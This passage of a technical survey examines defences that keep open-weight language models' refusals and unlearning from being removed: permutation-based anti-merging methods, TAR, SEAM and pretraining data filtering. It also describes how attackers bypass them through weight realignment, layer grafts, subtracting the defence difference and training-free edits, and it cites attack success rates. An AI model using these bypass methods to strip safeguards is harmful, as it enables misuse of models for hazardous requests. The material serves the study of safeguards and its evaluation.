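The proof suggests this could be happening. It expresses the recovered matrix as the base matrix plus, at most, part of τ. For a square matrix of full rank, that part is zero, so the method returns the base matrix exactly. CLIP's attention matrices are square when all the heads of a layer are taken together. The expression also doesn't contain the secret transformation, which would explain why the recovered scores for PaRaMS and MergeLock on the smaller CLIP model differ by no more than 0.02 points on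 any of the eight tasks.

The guarantee for MLPs is stronger. The method recovers the exact original order of the hidden units if τ is less than half the distance between the base matrix and its most similar reordering. Guo and colleagues state that ordinary fine-tuning easily meets this condition, but they don't report measuring it.

The evidence for the attack on attention weights therefore comes from the experiments. The best evidence is that the recovered models still work on their own. On the smaller CLIP model, average accuracy after recovery from PaRaMS or MergeLock was 88.8%, the same as before the defence was applied.

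The merged scores are harder to interpret because CLIP can do some of these tasks without fine-tuning. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model, without fine-tuning, identifies 59.4% of car types and 60.3% of the scenes in RESISC45, a set of aerial images. The undefended eight-model merge does no better, at 55.5% and 60.2%, so recovery on those two tasks shows only that the merged model is no longer broken. On traffic signs, the model without fine-tuning scores 32.3%, the undefended merge 63.2% and the recovered merge 61.5%, which is better evidence that the recovered merge has a skill learned in fine-tuning.

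None of these results shows how much of the change in the attention weights the method recovers. Putting the base model's attention weights into the protected model and comparing the scores would test this, but Guo and colleagues don't report such a control. If the base weights did equally well, the recovered model would in effect combine fine-tuned MLPs with base attention. It could then also lose some refusals, since the transplants between safety-trained models and their counterparts suggested that attention weights contribute to refusal. Nobody has measured refusals in a recovered model.

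### Making the fine-tuning change larger

Since the attack relies on a small τ, Guo and colleagues propose enlarging it. Their counter-defence adds a penalty during fine-tuning for every attention matrix that stays too close to the base:

penalty = max(0, ρ‖W_base‖ − ‖W − W_base‖)

With ρ = 0.05, the penalty disappears once the weights have moved by 5% of the base matrix's size. (The paper prints min instead of max, apparently by mistake, since min would reverse the effect it describes.) After training, the developer transforms the attention weights as in MergeLock.

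The table shows accuracy in percent. The middle columns give the merged model's accuracy on the protected model's task.

| Model and defence | Merged, no recovery attempt | Merged, after recovery | Protected model on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP, no defence | 67.2 | – | 88.8 |
| Smaller CLIP, larger change | 4.6 | 27.4 | 88.1 |
| Larger CLIP, no defence | 84.6 | – | 94.3 |
| Larger CLIP, larger change | 4.5 | 29.3 | 93.7 |
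| GPT-2, no defence | 68.8 | – | 81.9 |
| GPT-2, larger change | 52.3 | 54.9 | 81.0 |

The protected model's accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. An earlier defence, MergeGuard, also acts during training, spreading the fine-tuning change across the weights so that it conflicts with other models' changes. In the same tests on the smaller CLIP model, MergeGuard left the merged model with 34.0% accuracy before a recovery attempt and 50.6% after it, and lowered the protected model's own accuracy to 86.3%.

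However, Guo and colleagues tested their counter-defence only against their own attack, which they designed for ordinary fine-tuned models. They did not test an attacker who knew about the penalty and adapted to it. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025), which introduced MergeGuard, included two adaptive attacks.

An adaptive attacker might well do better, because a change of 5% leaves the base weights twenty times as large as τ. They still dominate the published matrix, so the rearrangement should remain visible. The attack may instead fail because returning attention weights close to the base discards a change that the model now depends on. The size of the change mattered little beyond a certain point, as raising ρ from 0.02 to 0.08 reduced accuracy after recovery only from 28.8% to 26.4%.

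Jang and colleagues take a different approach, called TRAP², which doesn't hide the weights at all. Merging usually changes the strength of each update, and an equal average of two models halves both. They therefore train the update to work at full strength and fail at other strengths:

objective = loss at full strength − λ × average loss at other strengths

On the smaller CLIP model, average accuracy at full strength was 88.1% with or without this training. The method also works for LoRA updates published without the base weights. The earlier defences don't work properly on these updates because the matrix and its inverse have to act on the full weights. Applying MergeLock to such an update alone reduced the model's own accuracy from 88.1% to about 6%.

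Jang and colleagues cite merges that bypass safety alignment as one motivation, but they tested their method on image classification. In principle, their training would suit a developer who fears that someone will dilute the model with its base model, which weakens the update. The training offers no obvious protection against a graft that keeps the update at full strength, such as subtracting an independently obtained safety vector.

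### Using these defences to protect a safeguard

A developer worried about unsafe grafts wants much the same result as one protecting intellectual property. If every merge with an unprotected relative produces a broken model, nobody can combine the protected model's skills with the relative's willingness to answer harmful requests. PaRaMS damaged both parents' skills in the merged model, so the result would be as useless for harmful requests as for harmless ones. This would probably stop someone who only runs standard merging software.

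But these transformations do not stop the exchange of whole layers. In all three methods, the matrix and its inverse cancel within a single attention block or MLP, and MergeBarrier's polynomial also stays within the MLP. The residual stream keeps its coordinates, so a transformed layer receives the same input and adds the same, or nearly the same, output as before. A hybrid of transformed layers and base layers should therefore behave like one made with the untransformed layers, and activation stitching should work too. The developer could block both by also rotating the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues observed would leave a model's behaviour unchanged, but none of the three methods does this. An attacker could probably use a public base model to recover that rotation too.

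The protection also works only against donors made before the transformation. A model fine-tuned from the published weights keeps their new arrangement, because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. If somebody fine-tunes the published model to comply with harmful requests and releases the result, others can merge it with the protected model as easily as if the developer had not transformed the weights.

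Property protection also assumes a different attacker from the one safeguards face. Wei and colleagues showed that if a defence leaves the model's function intact, an attacker can get around it by training a fresh copy of the base model on the protected model's answers. In their test, a merge with such a copy reached 82.3%, almost the undefended score. They dismissed this attack as impractical because it costs more than fine-tuning a new model, so a free-rider would gain nothing. That reasoning doesn't apply to safeguards, because one capable team could do the work and publish the result for everyone else. Such a team could also fine-tune the protected model directly, which none of these transformations prevents.

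The transformation would also stop ordinary users from merging the model with existing specialist models from the same base, or from repairing its refusals by adding a safety vector computed from older sibling models. MergeLock's secret key would let approved users do both, but a developer can't expect the key to stay secret for long after giving it to many people.

### If the base model was never published

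Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker has the base model, which some developers don't release. But the attacker could use any untransformed sibling as the reference instead, with almost the same success, because fine-tuning moves siblings only slightly away from their common base and so from each other. To prevent this, the developer would have to transform every release, including the earliest.

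Even a different secret transformation for each release would probably not prevent merging. To merge two releases, an attacker only needs to align them with each other, not restore either one to its original arrangement. Both are rearranged copies of the same base weights, apart from small changes made by fine-tuning, so each can serve as the reference for the other. Nobody has published a test of this case.

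A model close enough to the protected one to make a good merge is usually also close enough to reveal how the weights were rearranged, which lets an attacker undo the defence. Without such a model, the transformation is hard to undo, but there is also little to merge with, so the protection comes from the developer's decision to withhold related models.

Even a model without a public base model isn't completely safe from realignment. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied repeated transformation of the weights as a defence against thieves who copy a model from a server. They found that rearranged weights can be put into a consistent order without a base model for comparison, although some training was then needed to restore performance. If the base model later leaks or the developer publishes it, copies of the protected model that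 people have already downloaded lose whatever protection the transformation gave them.

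## Tamper-resistant models and edits that involve no training

Rearranging a model's weights does not prevent fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training addresses this threat by changing the model so that its safeguard survives later attempts to train it away. The two best-known methods, TAR and SEAM, are both designed around the training steps an attacker would take. Grafting involves no training, and there appears to be no published test of either method against merging or layer transplants.

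### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. They assume an attacker who has the weights and can afford perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning, but who could not come close to pretraining a new model. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, which needn't be robust. Training then repeats this loop:

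1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful material, as an attacker would. The simulated attacks last 64 steps.
2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy has become.
3. Adjust the original weights slightly so that the same attack would leave a less harmful model.
4. In the same update, penalise errors on harmless text, along with any drift in the model's internal activations on that text.

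If θ stands for the weights, the training minimises

λ₁ × average harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × loss of ability(θ)

where the average runs over the simulated attacks, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Working out the adjustment in step 3 exactly would mean differentiating through the whole attack. TAR takes a shortcut and treats the attack's change to the weights as a fixed offset. It computes the gradient on the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

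Earlier work measured harm by the attacker's loss and rewarded the model when that loss was high. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this reward taught the model to make the loss spike during the first few steps of an attack, after which it fell again. For hazardous knowledge, they instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spreads its predictions over many possible next words. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

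TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, where guessing would score about 25%. The hazardous questions come from WMDP. RMU is the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text.

| Hazardous subject | Undefended | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
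|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

The attacks undid most of RMU's effect and little of TAR's, but TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals: after five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. TAR was also weaker against attacks that train small add-on matrices and against some learning rates not used in its training.

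Later researchers found less protection than was claimed in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their 2025 comparisons because training it took a lot of compute and was easy to get wrong, and because two earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. The team tuned each attack separately for each of 21 open-weight models and kept the most harmful result among attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Attacks raised every model's score above 0.74. Under its most harmful attack, TAR's published checkpoint scored 0.12 lower than the undefended model did under its own, the largest improvement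 among the five published defended checkpoints. But before any attack, the TAR checkpoint scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 24%. When the team trained three models with TAR themselves, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the others.

### How SEAM makes harmful training damage the model

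SEAM accepts that an attacker may train the model, and tries to make the training ruin it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, start from the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient. Suppose g_harm is the gradient on harmful examples and g_useful the gradient on ordinary ones. After one small step of harmful training of size η, the loss on ordinary tasks is approximately

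loss before the step − η (g_harm · g_useful)

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for harmful tasks and ordinary tasks point in roughly opposite directions. Each training step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, harmful training would leave ordinary ability intact or even improve it.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, with g_harm = (3, 1) and g_useful = (−2, −1). A harmful training step with η = 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.3, −0.1). This lowers the harmful loss by about 1.0, as the attacker wanted, but raises the loss on ordinary tasks by about 0.7.

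SEAM's full objective has three terms. The first is the similarity between the two gradients. The second pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more steps to recover them and damages the model more in the process. The third trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without this third term, the model's general performance fell almost to chance before any attack.

In one test, Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on seven categories of harmful requests and attacked it with examples from seven others. Each cell shows a classifier's harmfulness score followed by the average score on four general tests, both in percent.

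| Fine-tuning attack | Undefended Llama 2 7B | With SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 51.6 | 3.8 / 50.9 |
| Weakest | 27.1 / 51.9 | 11.7 / 49.7 |
| Middle | 79.2 / 49.1 | 0.0 / 37.3 |
| Strongest | 77.5 / 48.9 | 0.0 / 26.6 |

The strong attacks destroyed the model, as intended. The weakest worked slightly better for the attacker, leaving the model with a harmfulness of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. That meets Wang and colleagues' definition of a compromised model, which requires harmfulness above 10% and a general score above 30%. They list adaptive attacks and very large models among the things still to test. The TamperBench study did not include SEAM.

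### Moves that neither objective covers

TAR's first term measures harm only at attack(θ), the weights that a simulated fine-tuning run reaches from the protected model. It does not measure harm in a mixture of the protected model and a donor, or in a hybrid that contains the donor's layers. SEAM's constraint is narrower still, since it concerns the angle between two gradients at the protected weights. Averaging two checkpoints requires no gradients, so it does not trigger SEAM's trap, which acts on gradient steps.

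In the two-weight example, changing the weights by (−0.2, +0.5) lowers both losses by about 0.1, although the gradients are almost exactly opposed, with a cosine of −0.99. Some change will lower both losses unless the cosine is exactly −1. Fine-tuning on harmful examples alone wouldn't find it, because it follows only the harmful gradient. A graft moves the weights toward the donor's, and that direction may or may not lower both losses.

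Newer work takes the same narrow view of the threat, assuming that the attacker trains the model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) addresses the sensible concern that somebody could teach a released model a forbidden capability by training it on new data.

### Subtracting the defence

If the undefended starting checkpoint S is public, the defence is a known difference in weights, d = P − S, where P is the defended checkpoint. As with a safety vector, subtracting all of d from P only gives back S, which the attacker already had, however well P resists fine-tuning. TAR and SEAM were developed on models that people can download, as most academic research on defences has to be. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) openly state the condition that would rule this out for their own defence of refusals, namely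 that the attacker has no access to the checkpoint from before the defence was applied.

The rest of this subsection is argument, because nobody has measured mixtures of a tamper-resistant model with its starting checkpoint.

In the published cases a mixture would have little to offer. TAR's models know less than the model they came from, so moving part of the way back could at best recover some of the lost ability, and moving all the way back recovers all of it. Mixtures become interesting only if the developer has also added a skill, s, before publishing the defended model:

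P = S + s + d

Subtracting the whole difference between P and S still gives S. A partial mixture weakens both the skill and the defence, so it would be useful only if it weakened the skill less. That is possible, since one of Hu and colleagues' mixtures of Gemma with its base model kept far more of its gain in mathematics than of its gain on the toxicity test.

TAR's training gives some reason to expect the two models' layers to be compatible. Its second loss term keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of the starting model, and a layer transplant depends on that similarity. Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models generally stay very close to their pretrained weights, though nobody has reported how far TAR or SEAM moves a model's weights.

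Interpolating between P and S could also run into trouble. Because SEAM's gradients are opposed, many of the directions that restore harmful answers also damage ordinary ability, at least near P. Models along the straight line from P to S could therefore get worse before they improve, which would be a loss barrier of the kind that ruins ordinary merges. TAR may protect part of that line by accident, if its simulated attacks tend to move the weights back towards S. Neither effect would necessarily stop a hybrid made of whole layers, because it doesn't lie on that line.

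A developer has both checkpoints and could settle most of this before release by testing a range of mixtures and hybrids.

### The nearest evidence

None of the nine kinds of tampering in TamperBench uses a second model, so none is a graft. Eight are forms of fine-tuning: two on harmless data, two on openly harmful data, one on harmful data in French, and three on harmful data combined with phrasing borrowed from jailbreaks. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

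Latent adversarial training, a related defence, has been tested against something close to a graft. A Llama 3.1 model trained this way kept refusing under Sharma and Trivedi's whole-answer stitch. Hossain and colleagues tested a different Llama 3 checkpoint with the same kind of training, and after malicious tampering it refused about as rarely as the undefended model. The comparison is loose because the checkpoints differ and the first one also refused many harmless requests. Still, the results suggest that resistance to a graft and resistance to fine-tuning are separate properties, and that a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

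Proud and Fram found the same kind of gap within a single experiment. They trained three copies of a model to keep refusing after a particular training-free edit. Those copies still refused at least 89% of requests after the edit, while copies with ordinary refusal training refused none. Eight steps of harmful fine-tuning removed the refusals from both groups.

For TAR and SEAM themselves, the closest evidence concerns edits and prompts that need neither training nor a donor. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied two well-known methods of this sort. They summarise the result as a rise in harmful responses from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the set of requests. (One starting rate was in fact 29%, for TAR on the HarmBench requests.)

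TAR held up much better than SEAM. The table shows the percentage of BeaverTails requests that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered harmfully. In the last column, a request counts as answered if any of 96 differently edited versions answered it.

| Defence | No attack | One edited version, chosen beforehand | Any of 96 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 2 | 58 | 73 |
| TAR | 5 | 6 | 26 |

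The middle column better indicates how a single altered model would behave, and TAR's result there barely changed. TAR did worse on another set of requests, AdvBench, where one edited version answered 30% harmfully, compared with 84% for SEAM. Some of TAR's robustness may come from its loss of general ability, which also makes it less able to give a harmful answer. In the same study, it scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model.

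Kuo and colleagues then added a defence that simulates one of the two methods during training. It improved resistance but left the models far from safe. On a small Gemma model, it reduced the rate of harmful responses under that method from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. On Llama 3.1, the defence alone made no difference to fine-tuning attacks. When it was combined with TAR, fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and the training-free method 67%.

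*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures in three other models, one of which has a self-destructive safeguard. It recommends that developers test the effects of changing prompts, internal representations and weights before they release a model.

This evidence shows that a model trained to resist one way of changing it can remain open to another, but not how well a graft would work. A graft could be more effective than these methods because it can bring in knowledge that the protected model has lost, or less effective if the two sets of weights no longer work together.

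### What resistance to fine-tuning is still worth

People who build these defences can fairly answer that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible. As Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The practical aim is to make recovery difficult. Casper and colleagues likewise say that anti-tampering methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. By that standard, a defence that doesn't stop grafts can still be worth having, because fine-tuning is the most flexible attack. It needs no related model and can teach a model things that none of its relatives know.

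Modest protection is also easier to achieve than the headline results suggest. Hossain and colleagues limited one fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. One defence, Booster, reduced the harm score after this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it did little against the attack at full strength. Protection at that level might stop a company's routine fine-tuning from accidentally weakening a safeguard.

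A deliberate attacker can choose whichever method produces a good enough model with the least effort. If a defence lengthens fine-tuning from an hour to a week, but a graft takes ten minutes and works as well, the defence doesn't slow the attacker down. If no suitable donor exists, the attacker has to spend the week fine-tuning. How much protection resistance to fine-tuning provides therefore depends on which other models people can download.

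Proud and Fram's definition of success could cover grafting. It requires the removed capability to stay below a threshold under the worst attack that fits a given budget, and grafts need so little computing that they fit almost any budget. However, the attacks Proud and Fram ran were fine-tuning and direct edits to the protected model.

### Withholding unprotected siblings

A developer can also try to deny attackers a donor by applying the safeguard before the first release and never publishing the base model or any other unprotected checkpoint. The condition that Muhamed and colleagues assume would then hold in practice. Without a public base model, the safety-floor argument would also no longer apply.

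Withholding donor models works only until someone fine-tunes the protected model to comply and publishes the result as a new donor. Many such fine-tuned models already exist, so this probably wouldn't take long.

Tamper-resistant training could help here, since it aims to make that new donor hard to produce. Both measures are needed, because even with TAR the original checkpoint can serve as a donor unless it is withheld, and without something like TAR anybody can produce a replacement with a short training run.

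Withholding base models would hinder researchers who use them to study how training changes behaviour, and outsiders could no longer check a developer's claims by comparing a protected model with its original. It is also too late for model families whose base models are already public.

### Filtering hazardous text before pretraining

If no model in the family ever learns the hazardous material, the developer has no dangerous model to withhold. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

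The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two keywords from a list, and the second uses a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in the final phase.

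The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

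O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted this better than existing post-training safeguards did, by more than a factor of ten. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the processing of harmful material, but did not restore any hazardous knowledge to the filtered models.

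Ten thousand steps is still not much training. One of these attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good hazardous text to train on to be harder. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing the WMDP datasets and tests, which are only a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material.

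Filtering should also make grafts harder, because a donor with the filtered-out knowledge would have to come from another pretraining run, but nobody has tested this. Even two runs of a small model on nearly identical text produced models that were almost unrelated by Ritch's measure. Other researchers could try the graft directly, because O'Brien and colleagues published an unfiltered model with the same architecture and mostly the same data as their filtered ones.

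The protection would be weaker if a developer trained one model for most of pretraining and then split it into filtered and unfiltered versions, because the two would share most of their pretraining. An attacker who trained a filtered model on the missing material might also be able to reuse the weight update on later models from the same family, as Lin and colleagues did with languages.

Filtering has other limits:

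- **Information supplied in the prompt.** The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.
- **Behaviour.** Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge and poorly for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply, which a model can pick up without any particular set of facts.
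- **Scale and subject.** The models were small, had no chat training and covered only biology. Casper and colleagues report that one implementation of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that it is unclear whether filtering can separate closely linked skills such as attacking and defending computer systems.

Before pretraining begins, the developer must also choose which data to filter out. If an evaluation later reveals a dangerous capability, removing it by filtering means retraining the model from scratch, whereas TAR, SEAM and unlearning can be applied to the existing model.
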